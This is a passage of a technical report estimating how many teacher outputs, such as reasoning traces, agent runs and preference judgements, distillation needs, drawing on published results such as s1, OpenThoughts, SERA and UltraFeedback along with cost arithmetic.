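LIMO, a project by Ye and colleagues from about the same time, used even fewer examples. It trained a Qwen model of the same size on 817 traces and reported scores of 56.3 percent on AIME 2024, 44.6 on AIME 2025, 94.8 on MATH and 66.7 on GPQA Diamond. These scores are close to s1.1's, except on GPQA, where LIMO led by six points. According to Li and colleagues, the LIMO team selected both the questions and R1's responses by hand, so the 817 traces must have taken more than 817 requests.

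Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and China Mobile, got better results with the same 1,000 questions in *Beyond Scaling Law*. They first tested four open models as teachers for the same student model. The best teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, although the much larger Qwen3-235B scored higher on the exams itself. The researchers then removed wrong solutions, along with questions the student found easy, and added several different solutions to each remaining question. The table shows the student's AIME scores after each change to the training set.

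| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.6 | 53.5 |
| One QwQ trace per question | 1,000 | 79.6 | 73.2 |
| Correct traces only | 830 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| Correct traces, hard questions only | 237 | 79.4 | 72.3 |
| Several different traces per hard question | 965 | 81.9 | 77.3 |

Training on 237 examples produced nearly the whole gain. But the student in this table is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek had already trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. The 237 or 965 examples refined a model that could already reason, so these results don't show how many examples it takes to create one. The filter also kept only 237 of the 830 correctly solved questions, which suggests that most of s1's questions were already too easy for this student.

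Building the set also took more than 965 traces. Trying four teachers on 1,000 questions takes 4,000 traces, and finding several different solutions to a question means sampling more than are kept. All four teachers are open models, so none of this required a proprietary service. A developer comparing proprietary teachers in the same way would have to request all those traces from the providers.

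### What the student has to know already

Two of these studies trained other students on s1's questions with R1's traces. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Student | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (Wu and colleagues) | 81.0 → 93.2 | 48.5 → 62.6 |
| phi-4 (Wu and colleagues) | 79.6 → 88.4 | 51.0 → 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Li and colleagues) | 49.1 → 59.4 | 29.0 → 36.9 |

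All three students gained between 9 and 12 points on MATH, but their errors fell by different amounts: 64 percent for Qwen, 43 percent for Microsoft's phi-4 and only 20 percent for Llama. On AIME 2024, Qwen and phi-4 both started at about 18 percent. Qwen reached 57.1 percent and phi-4 reached 42.9 percent.

Llama's smaller size can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek trained a Llama model of the same size on 800,000 examples, also with R1 as the teacher, and it scores 89.1 percent on MATH. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters can learn to solve these problems, but 1,000 examples are far too few to teach it. Li and colleagues' own results suggest the same. Trained on random examples from their collection, the Llama student scored 57.8 percent on MATH with 1,000 examples, 61.3 with 10,000, 67.5 with 100,000 and 72.3 with 500,000. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B scored 86.3 with 1,000 examples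 and only about two points more with 100,000.

The most likely difference is what each model learned before the researchers trained it. Sun and colleagues chose Qwen partly because earlier research had found that Qwen models already check their work, backtrack and set intermediate goals, while Llama models do not. Muennighoff and colleagues picked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct because it generally matched or beat larger open models at mathematics. A small set of traces may teach such a model to use these habits at length on hard problems. A model without these habits has to learn them and some of the mathematics as well.

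The subject also has to be fairly narrow. Li and colleagues drew their questions from many fields, and 10,000 random examples took the Llama student to 61.3 percent on MATH. Training on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, another open collection, took it to 72.3 percent, though it did worse on GPQA Diamond than with Li and colleagues' examples. Li and colleagues attribute their weaker mathematics results to their questions, which mostly do not resemble those in the tests. Small sets of mathematics examples help less on broad knowledge. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate subjects, LIMO's 817 examples raised the Llama student from 21.9 to 23.9 percent, and s1's raised it from 21.9 to 27.2. The best score from 500,000 broader examples was 33.0.

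Checkable answers are useful mainly for choosing the examples. The *s1* difficulty filter worked because each question had a reference solution, though the team then kept many wrong traces. Wu and colleagues removed 170 questionable traces from a set of 1,000 and gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points on AIME 2025, while MATH fell slightly. Their method also worked for programming, where software can test the answers. With 925 examples, the R1-distilled student rose from 10.4 to 28.4 percent on LiveCodeBench's hard programming problems and from 88.4 to 90.3 percent on the easy ones. None of these studies covers a task such as writing an essay, which has no single right answer.

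### New ability or latent ability?

The *s1* result might mean that the student learned to reason from 1,000 examples, or that it could already reason and learned when to do so. Sun and colleagues investigated this by dividing the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty. Without further training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved more than half of the easy problems but only about 10 percent of the medium ones. After SFT on about 1,000 R1-style traces, similar models solved around 90 percent of the medium problems.

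The study's definition of "medium" exaggerates the jump. It sorted the problems by how well existing models, including s1.1 and LIMO, did on them, so the medium problems are partly those that models trained on small sets can solve. Other parts of the study do not have this weakness. Models needed at least 500 traces to reach 90 percent on the medium problems, and it made no difference whether the traces came from algebra, calculus, geometry or another field. Models trained on different fields also solved the medium problems in much the same way. GPT-4o mini judged about half of their solutions almost identical to R1's and the rest mostly similar. If the student were learning mathematics from the traces, training on calculus should help less with geometry than training on geometry does. The results fit better with the student learning a general way of working and applying it to mathematics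 it already knew.

By contrast, models trained on about 1,000 traces solved about 25 percent of the hard problems. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the training set's size, then levelled off at about 65 percent, even for models that other researchers had trained on 114,000 and about a million traces. Models trained with reinforcement learning or given tools such as Python scored higher. All the models struggled on the very hardest problems.

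Sun and colleagues explain the difference by the number of steps that have to go right. If a solution needs several steps and the model gets step *i* right with probability s_i, independently of the others, its chance of solving the whole problem is

P = s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n

In one test, a geometry problem was split into four parts. LIMO solved the parts in 100, 87.5, 87.5 and 25 percent of attempts. Multiplying those rates gives 19 percent, and LIMO solved the whole problem in 12.5 percent of attempts. QwQ-32B, which had been through large-scale reinforcement learning, solved the last part 87.5 percent of the time and the whole problem 75 percent of the time. These success rates are rough because each comes from only eight attempts, but they show how one unreliable step can make a long solution fail.

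The models trained on small sets could often find the right solution, but not reliably. Given several attempts at each problem, they solved as many AIME 2024 problems at least once as R1 did, but their average accuracy was far lower. A developer can sometimes improve accuracy in such cases by sampling repeatedly and choosing the most common answer. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with the student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before it was trained on the traces. Even with 64 answers per problem, it did not match s1. The traces therefore changed what the model could readily produce, even if it already had the underlying knowledge.

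*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of earlier research, in which models trained on worked solutions do well on familiar kinds of problems but often fail on unseen ones or on problems that combine several skills. The hard AIME problems have many steps that depend on earlier ones, so a model that mostly copies a style of reasoning would probably struggle with them.

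Small students need much more data. Kim, Cho and Han (2026), in *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on traces that two teachers, R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking, had improved by criticising each other's work. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 22.0 percent before this training to 28.1 percent after 10,000 examples and 35.1 percent after 50,000, with no sign of levelling off. Kim and colleagues chose 50,000 partly because earlier work had found a dip between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, but no dip appears in their own results.

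Kim and colleagues describe their set of 50,000 examples as 12 times smaller than the 600,000 reasoning examples behind DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. But their student was that same DeepSeek model, so the 50,000 examples came on top of the 600,000. The two teachers each write a solution to every problem and revise it in two rounds, so each problem takes six requests. If each example came from its own problem, the 50,000 examples took at least 300,000 requests, half of them to Gemini. The reported training time, 8.8 hours on an H100 chip, includes neither these requests nor the student's earlier training on DeepSeek's examples.

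The extra work raised the share of correct mathematical solutions from the teachers from 64.1 to 83.5 percent. Most of the benefit came from the better data rather than the special training method, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same 50,000 solutions reached 33.4 percent on AIME 2025.

The method also had less effect on students that could already reason well. Training on Kim and colleagues' data raised the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's newer Qwen3 from 65.6 to 70.3 percent on AIME 2025, and the 30-billion-parameter version from 70.9 to 73.2. Wu and colleagues had used 1,000 R1 traces to raise the older Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 10 to 46.9 percent on the same exam. A gain that large depends on a student that knows the mathematics but does not yet reason at length, and more and more new open models already do so when they are released.

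## What do large collections of answers, worked solutions and agent runs add?

Small sets of traces work when the student model already has most of a skill and the developer wants to improve only that skill. Developers who want many skills at once, or who start from a weaker student, still collect hundreds of thousands or millions of outputs. The best evidence on what the extra outputs add comes from open projects, which publish their data along with scores for models trained on different amounts of it.

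### From 52,000 answers to 20 billion tokens

Stanford researchers set the pattern in March 2023 with Alpaca, the dataset that Chen and colleagues later filtered. They gave an OpenAI model a small pool of tasks written by people and asked it to write more, with answers. They reported paying OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples, or about one cent each. A single request could return up to 20 tasks, so the dataset took far fewer requests than it has examples. By that summer, Microsoft had collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4 for its Orca model.

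The number of prompts has not grown much since then, but the responses have become much longer. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives 939,000 examples for the SFT set behind OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, and Lambert still puts SFT sets at around a million prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the institute's next family, including a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen3 of the same size with about a sixth as many training tokens. Lambert, who worked on the project, writes in Interconnects that its SFT set held 20 billion tokens. That is an average of 20,000 tokens per example if the set had a million examples, or almost 7,000 if it had three million, compared with 750 in LIMA.

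At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, 20 billion tokens from a proprietary teacher would cost $200,000. Lambert considers a set of 200 billion tokens very reasonable, and that would cost $2 million. The Olmo team avoided this cost by producing synthetic data with millions of GPU hours on the Frontier supercomputer and with research credits for cloud computing.

### What 1.2 million worked solutions bought

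*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public study of a large reasoning dataset. After more than 1,000 experiments, the team built OpenThoughts3, which contains 850,000 solutions in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than the student in *s1*.

The team began with a large pool of questions, including 3 million in mathematics, and used small proprietary models from OpenAI to find the harder ones. For programming, GPT-4o mini rated each question's difficulty. For mathematics and science, GPT-4.1 mini answered each question, and the team kept the questions with the longest answers. QwQ-32B, the open Alibaba model, then wrote 16 solutions to each remaining question, so the 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions.

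Most of the requests to proprietary models therefore went into choosing questions. If GPT-4.1 mini answered each of the 3 million mathematics questions once, the team spent about 3.5 requests on selection for each mathematics example it kept. Writing the solution took one more request, for a total of about 4.5, compared with at least 188 for each s1 example. Both projects kept roughly one question in 60, but Guha and colleagues needed fewer requests because they used each chosen question 16 times and made only one selection call per candidate.

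The solutions in a sample of 12,000 average about 11,600 tokens each, which suggests the whole set contains about 14 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, generating them with a proprietary teacher model would have cost about $140,000.

The next table gives the student's scores, in percent, before training and after training on sets of three sizes. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in examples between 12,000 and 1.2 million.

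| Test | No training | 12,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 17.5 |
| MATH | 70.8 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 4.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 11.9 |

A hundred times more data doubled the AIME score but added only 6 points on MATH, nearly all of them before 100,000 examples. Gains on GPQA slowed similarly, with 21 points from the first 12,000 examples and 8 from the next 1.2 million. In programming, by contrast, most of the gain came last. Guha and colleagues' programming scores dipped at 100,000 examples, but only on easy problems, while scores on medium and hard problems kept rising. Repeating the training and testing on the same data did not fully explain such dips, so the average gain over the whole range is safer to use than the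 change at any single step.

MATH scores flattened before AIME scores at least partly because they had little room left to rise above 90 percent. Sun and colleagues' formula for multi-step problems suggests another probable reason. A student that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves 81 percent of two-step problems and 35 percent of ten-step problems. Raising its reliability to 95 percent per step adds 9 points on the short problems and 25 on the long ones. Extra examples may keep improving reliability long after the student has learned how to approach a problem, and the benefit appears mainly on tests with long solutions.

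A larger collection can also cover more subjects, which matters because training on one subject does little for some others and can harm them. The next table shows averages of two or three tests per subject, all with QwQ-32B as the teacher.

| Training set | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| 31,600 mathematics solutions | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 |
| 31,600 programming solutions | 58.7 | 29.5 | 44.6 |
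| All 1.2 million, mixed | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.1 |

Training on mathematical reasoning helped a great deal with science but lowered the programming score by 6 points, so a developer who wants both mathematics and programming skills needs examples of both. Within one subject, however, quality mattered more than variety. When Guha and colleagues drew programming questions from their two best sources, the student averaged 27.3 percent on programming tests, compared with 20.8 percent when they spread the same number of questions across 16 sources.

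Weaker student models keep improving with more examples for longer than stronger ones do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.3 percent on MATH when Li and colleagues trained it on 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, and 83.8 percent when Guha and colleagues trained it on 100,000. That gain of 11.5 points is nearly twice the 6-point difference between the two teams' scores for the model before this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 6 points on MATH between 12,000 and 1.2 million examples, partly because it started from a much higher score.

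Results depend on the choice of examples as well as their number. Guha and colleagues trained the same Qwen student on another open collection of 1.4 million examples, and it averaged 42.1 percent over 12 tests, against 55.3 percent with OpenThoughts3. The OpenThoughts project's first large set, 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek's R1, took its 7-billion-parameter model to 29.3 percent on AIME 2024, while the later recipe reached 54.3 percent with 100,000 examples.

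Grading the solutions mostly did not help. Guha and colleagues produced 63,200 mathematics solutions and tried several ways of selecting the best half. Training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6 percent, training on the half that passed a GPT check gave 40.0, and training on all of them gave 41.9. On their earlier 114,000-example set, however, removing solutions that failed verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average by 3 points and raised a 32-billion-parameter student's by 2.4. A developer with a small student can probably skip grading and save up to one request per solution.

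By contrast, shortening the solutions roughly halved the student's average score on four tests, from 51.4 to 26.3 percent. The researchers deleted the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work, marked by words such as "wait", which cut the average solution from 11,600 tokens to about 300. A developer collecting reasoning data can make fewer requests by reusing questions and skipping checks, but cannot use many fewer tokens.

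### What do agent runs teach?

Agent runs cover skills that a worked solution does not show, such as finding the right file in a large program or deciding when a repair is finished. Agent runs also cost more to produce, partly because the teacher needs a working computer environment.

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) reported in *SERA* how scores changed as they trained on more agent runs. They tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problem reports from real software projects. For each report, the agent must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The student was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the main teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.AI.

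Earlier methods planted bugs in a program and kept only the runs that fixed them, which required a good set of tests for every program. Shen and colleagues used a cheaper method. They chose a function at random from one of 121 code collections and told the teacher, in vague terms, that it had a certain kind of bug. The teacher explored the code, made a change and wrote a description of it. In a second run, the teacher tried to reproduce the change from the description alone. The researchers then compared the two versions line by line to see how much of the change the second run had reproduced.

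With training sets of up to 7,400 runs, students trained on runs that reproduced the whole change did no better than students trained on unchecked runs. The team suggests that a model learns to navigate code and turn an instruction into an edit even from a failed run. They add that correct code may become essential once a model has mastered those skills, but they could not test this.

The costs below include both producing the runs through Z.AI's paid service and training the student.

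| Runs | SWE-bench Verified (percent) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4 | |
| 400 | 33.5 | $37 |
| 750 | 36.4 | $69 |
| 1,500 | 38.9 | $138 |
| 3,000 | 39.7 | $275 |
| 4,200 | 41.8 | $386 |
| 7,400 | 44.0 | $679 |
| 16,000 | 46.6 | $1,469 |

The first 400 runs added 9 points, and each tenfold increase after that added about 8. Each score averages three training attempts, and scores from identical set-ups in this study typically differed by more than a point, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Shen and colleagues cut each run to at most about 32,000 tokens, the student model's limit, so the 16,000 runs hold at most about half a billion tokens, far fewer than OpenThoughts3's 14 billion.

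The researchers' fitted curve predicts that matching the teacher's 50.5 percent would cost about $9,000. At 9.2 cents per run, that is roughly 98,000 runs, about six times the largest set on the curve, so the prediction is uncertain. Matching the teacher on a single program took far fewer runs. After training on 8,000 runs on Django, a widely used web framework, the student solved 52.2 percent of the Django problems in the test, compared with the teacher's 51.2 percent. Training on general runs did not reach that level even with 16,000. The difference between student and teacher is within the noise, so the student may not have beaten its teacher, and the base model had probably seen Django's public code in pretraining. The experiment still shows that much of the volume is needed to cover many programs.

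Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They trained the same Qwen3-32B on 100,000 agent runs by a compressed version of GLM-4.7, another open Z.AI model, and tested it on seven kinds of work. The scores are percentages. For each test, the team ran the agent with two programs and counted the better result, which may be why their SWE-bench score for the untrained model is higher than Shen and colleagues'.

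| Test | Before training | After 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| Calling software functions (BFCL-Parity) | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Medical tasks (MedAgentBench) | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| General assistance (GAIA-127) | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| Financial research (FinanceAgent-Terminal) | 9.3 | 44.0 |
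| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 |

The training tasks came from software problem reports, questions about using computers and questions about Tezos, a cryptocurrency. None of these sources is medical, yet the medical score rose by 41 points. Part of that gain probably comes from learning to operate the agent software, much as the student in *The Distillation Game* may have gained from learning to set out a solution. Nemotron-Terminal, a rival model trained with a different recipe, scored lower, averaging 40.9 percent, even though it was trained on 264,000 runs, more than twice as many.

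Reusing the same questions worked less well for agents than for reasoning. When Raoof and colleagues went from 31,600 runs to 100,000 by repeating their existing tasks, scores barely changed. The Tezos source had only 997 tasks, so supplying a quarter of the 100,000 runs would mean repeating each task about 25 times. They then had a language model rewrite those tasks into more than 21,000 versions. With the rewritten tasks, the same increase in runs added 7.7 points on a 100-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The rewriting introduced no new underlying problems, so different wording alone seems to have made the extra runs useful.

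Raoof and colleagues' work on an 8-billion-parameter student suggests that collecting more runs has limited benefit. The student averaged 24.3 percent on the seven tests after training on 10,000 runs and 27.4 percent after 100,000. Another copy averaged 27.9 percent after 10,000 runs followed by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks, which needed no further runs from a teacher. Reinforcement learning barely helped a student that had not first trained on runs, raising its average on three tests from 2.7 to 3.6 percent. The runs gave the student a starting point for learning by practice, and 10,000 were enough for that. Lambert sees a similar shift in commercial models, where reinforcement learning now contributes more to final performance and distillation less.

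### How many runs are in 13 million exchanges?

To convert exchanges into runs, one needs the average number of requests per run. Shen and colleagues examined 100 runs from an earlier collection, SWE-smith, and found an average of 35 calls per run after scaling them to 32,000 tokens. In their own collection they let the teacher take up to 115 steps. The conversion is simple:

runs = exchanges ÷ requests per run

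Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax and said they targeted agentic coding, tool use and orchestration. That would be 260,000 runs if each run took 50 requests, about 370,000 if each took 35, and about 113,000 if each took 115. Open collections are of the same order of magnitude. Nemotron-Terminal used 264,000 runs, and Shen and colleagues released more than 200,000, which would have taken about 7 million requests at 35 per run.

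Only some runs end up in a training set. For their best model, Shen and colleagues generated about 72,000 runs with GLM-4.6, a stronger open teacher, and trained on 25,224 of them. At 35 calls per run, that is about 100 requests for each example kept. At the same rate, 260,000 runs would yield about 91,000 examples. The true yield could be much higher, because half of the 72,000 were first runs. The team left these out of this model's training set, but its other tests found that training on first runs works about as well as training on second runs.

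The conversion also changes the token count. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 13 million exchanges contain 13 billion tokens of distinct text, which is less than Olmo 3's SFT set. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects assumes, the total would be 130 billion to 325 billion. Both figures can be right because the teacher reprocesses the run's history at every step. The larger figure is closer to the number of tokens the teacher processed, and the smaller one is closer to the amount of text a student could learn from.

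If each exchange were a single question with a complete answer, 13 million exchanges would supply up to 13 million examples, more than ten times as many as OpenThoughts3 contains.

### Why is the strongest model often not the best teacher?

In the OpenThoughts experiments, the student learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, even though R1 is the stronger model overall and beats QwQ by 23 points on one science test. The student averaged 71.6 percent on mathematics tests after training on 31,600 mathematics solutions from QwQ, and 64.8 percent after training on the same number from R1. Wu and colleagues compared four teachers and also found that QwQ was the best.

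The gap can be larger for agents. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers by training Qwen3-8B on their runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks, but its students averaged 11.9 percent over three tests, while students of the compressed GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2 percent. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which performs about as well as GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified. Training on about 4,800 Claude runs brought the student to 30.0 percent, while training on about 4,900 GLM-4.5-Air runs brought it to 38.5 percent.

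One likely reason is that proprietary services often hide some or all of the model's reasoning. When Shen and colleagues removed the reasoning from 4,200 of GLM-4.5-Air's runs, the student's score fell from 41.0 to 23.0 percent, slightly below the 24.4 percent it had scored without any training. They trained the student only once in that test, but the difference is far larger than the usual variation. Without the reasoning, the student may have little basis for working out why the teacher chose each action.

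Hidden reasoning can't explain why R1's outputs were worse training data than QwQ's, since both open models show their reasoning. The style of the output must matter too. Shen and colleagues think GLM-4.5-Air's advantage over Claude comes partly from its longer, more elaborate reasoning. Raoof and colleagues got their best results by discarding runs with fewer than five turns, and the improvement remained when they compared equal numbers of tokens. A very capable model may solve a task in a few steps that a weaker student model cannot follow, although neither team tested this directly.

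Formatting errors can also make a model a poor teacher. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus does well on mathematics, but it often leaves out the markers that testing software uses to find the start of its code. Student models trained on its programming answers scored 0.5 percent on programming tests, against 29.5 percent for those trained on QwQ's. The teacher's own programming scores were almost as low, for the same reason. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can adjust them.

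A stronger teacher helps in some conditions. GLM-4.6 scores about 10 points higher than GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified, but when the 32-billion-parameter student trained on 16,000 runs from one or the other, its scores were within half a point of each other. GLM-4.6 gave better results only in larger sets, where the student reached 49.5 percent with about 25,000 runs. An 8-billion-parameter student did equally well with either teacher. Proprietary teachers can also work well. With 64,000 tokens of context, the 32-billion-parameter student reached 48.5 percent after training on 5,319 runs by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 51.7 percent after training on 16,000 runs by GLM-4.5-Air.

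A developer can't know in advance which teacher will suit its student, and finding out takes far more outputs than the final set contains. Raoof and colleagues tried 95 ways of producing tasks, with 10,000 runs for each. That is up to 950,000 runs, more than nine times the final collection. At 35 calls per run, it would come to about 33 million requests, two and a half times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. Guha and colleagues tested 62 sources of questions with up to 31,600 R1 solutions each, or almost 2 million solutions, to find a recipe for a set of 1.2 million. Both projects used open teachers, so they didn't have to buy these outputs from a proprietary provider.

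Published recipes spare later developers part of this work, but they don't always work for a new student model. Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified after training on SWE-smith's runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Shen and colleagues trained the newer Qwen3-32B on data from the same source, it scored about 25 percent, hardly better than before the training.

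## How many judgements does a preference collection or a reward model need?

In most of the collections described so far, the student learned to reproduce a stronger model's text. The stronger model can also judge responses, and a developer can train on its stored judgements in two ways.

### How does a comparison become training data?

The judgements in preference pairs are opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident but wrong answer.

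The first way to use the verdicts is to train a reward model, which then needs no further requests. Developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. The developer modifies a language model to return a single number instead of text, then trains it to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under this formula. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, point out that this is a form of distillation, since the reward model learns to repeat the judge's verdicts.

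The second way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no reward model. It uses the same formula but defines a response's score by the student's own probabilities:

r = c × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the student's current probability of writing response y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the probability before this training began, and c is a constant. Raising the score of the preferred response now means making the student more likely to write it. The student doesn't need to generate responses during training, so one stored set of pairs is enough for the whole run.

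### How many requests does a pair take?

If a developer collects n responses to a prompt, they form n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so four responses form six. The number of requests depends on how many responses the judge sees at a time:

requests = prompts × judgements per prompt

| What the judge sees | Requests per prompt | Requests for 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All four responses at once | 1 | 60,000 |
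| One response at a time | 4 | 240,000 |
| One pair at a time | 6 | 360,000 |
| One pair at a time, in both orders | 12 | 720,000 |

Each row yields up to 360,000 pairs. Developers pay to have each pair judged in both orders because judges favour one position over the other. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 judge pairs in both orders. The largest chose the same position both times in 18 percent of pairs, and the smallest in 56 percent.

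In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four responses together, which takes fewer requests than scoring them separately. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of each in separate requests.

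Cui and colleagues describe the result as more than a million pieces of feedback, but collecting it took only about 320,000 to 512,000 requests. The critiques took about 256,000, and the scores took about 64,000 if one request covered all four qualities or 256,000 if each quality had its own. Three of the 17 models were proprietary, so generating their responses probably added about 45,000 requests.

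The scores alone gave 340,025 pairs, slightly fewer than the 383,802 possible, presumably because some responses tied. Each pair therefore took between 0.2 and 0.75 scoring requests, far fewer requests than each OpenThoughts3 or *s1* example took.

### What did the UltraFeedback pairs teach?

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model, UltraRM, from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, using GPT-4's pairs and about 410,000 pairs based on human preferences. On four sets of human choices, UltraRM picked the response that people preferred 71.0 percent of the time on average. A version trained on GPT-4's pairs alone reached 66.8 percent, and the best other open reward model with results on all four sets reached 60.1 percent.

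A reward model can improve a student's answers without further training of the student. The student model UltraLM-13B won 76.5 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model when it answered once, and 91.5 percent when it wrote 16 answers and the reward model, UltraRM, chose one.

The team then trained the student by reinforcement learning for 80 rounds of 512 attempts, and UltraRM scored all 40,960. The student's average win rate on three chat tests rose from 52.9 to 69.7 percent. Scoring those attempts directly with GPT-4 would have taken fewer requests than building the dataset did, so a reward model reduces the number of requests only if it is used repeatedly.

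GPT-4 judged both the training pairs and these tests, which could favour a student that had learned GPT-4's preferences. Human raters checked 266 of the comparisons and gave the student an average win rate of 64.3 percent, close to the 67.3 percent GPT-4 gave it. But its average score on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading rose only from 63.3 to 64.3 percent, and it remained behind ChatGPT in mathematics and programming. As with Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models, raters noticed an improvement that barely showed up in tests of ability.

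### What does a label cost?

Lee and colleagues compared the price of a GPT-4 label with that of a human one in 2023. The judge read 830 tokens, consisting of instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries, and wrote a 61-token explanation. At the prices of the time, judging each pair in both orders cost

2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

or about 6 cents. Google's annotation service charged people's work at about 11 cents per 50 words, which came to 67 cents for the 304 words in the same task. For the roughly 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset they used, that is about $5,500 against $62,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling.

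The gap has grown since. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which now includes 2026 prices, puts a human preference at $1 or more and a judgement by OpenAI's GPT-4o at less than one cent. These prices apply to short answers. A judge comparing two reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each reads more than 20,000 tokens, which costs at least 4 cents at the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier, or 8 cents if it judges the pair in both orders.

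Lee and colleagues found little difference in quality between students whose reward models were trained on cheap PaLM 2 labels and those whose reward models were trained on human labels. PaLM 2 labelled the summary pairs and two sets of conversations.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the SFT model (percent) | 71 | 73 |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the SFT model (percent) | 63 | 64 |
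| Replies that raters considered harmless (percent) | 88 | 76 |

Both kinds of student wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, and raters tend to like longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the summary figures to 59 and 61 percent, still almost equal.

Such tasks may not need a frontier judge. When the smallest PaLM 2 model, the same size as the student, did the labelling, it agreed with people 62.7 percent of the time, against 78.0 percent for the largest. Raters still preferred the resulting student's summaries to the SFT model's 68 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from the 71 percent for the student trained on the largest model's labels. Label quality does seem to matter, though. When Lee and colleagues changed only the large judge's instructions, its agreement with people rose from 76.1 to 78.0 percent, and raters preferred the student trained on the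 better labels 59 percent of the time. Summaries and everyday conversation are also easier to judge than a long proof or a large program, where a weak judge would probably miss more errors.

### Do recent projects still need so many judgements?

Newer open projects obtain some of their pairs without a judge. The original preference set for the small OLMo 2 1B model held responses from several models, ranked by a language model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a replacement that uses responses from two models and always marks the larger model's response as better. The researchers trained for 1,000 steps with 128 pairs in each, or 128,000 pairs if none repeated. Their rule avoided sending a frontier judge a request for every new pair.

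Although a size rule sometimes rewards the worse answer, *Olmo 3* reports that rule-based pairs and GPT-judged pairs improved different skills, and that a mixture gave the best overall results. The Olmo team's first attempt to update the OLMo 2 preference set used better models to write the responses, and it brought no gain. GPT-judged pairs did much better once the team made sure that the two responses in each pair differed clearly in quality. The best number of pairs depended on the skill, so adding more pairs won't always raise every score.

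A few thousand pairs can be enough for a narrow purpose. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports DPO experiments on reasoning that used 16,500 pairs, some with responses from the *s1* project's 32-billion-parameter model. As few as 1,000 pairs, chosen because their two responses differed most in reasoning quality, improved the student model both on the kind of task it trained on and on others. Training on 5,000 such pairs gave results comparable to those from the full set, and sometimes better.

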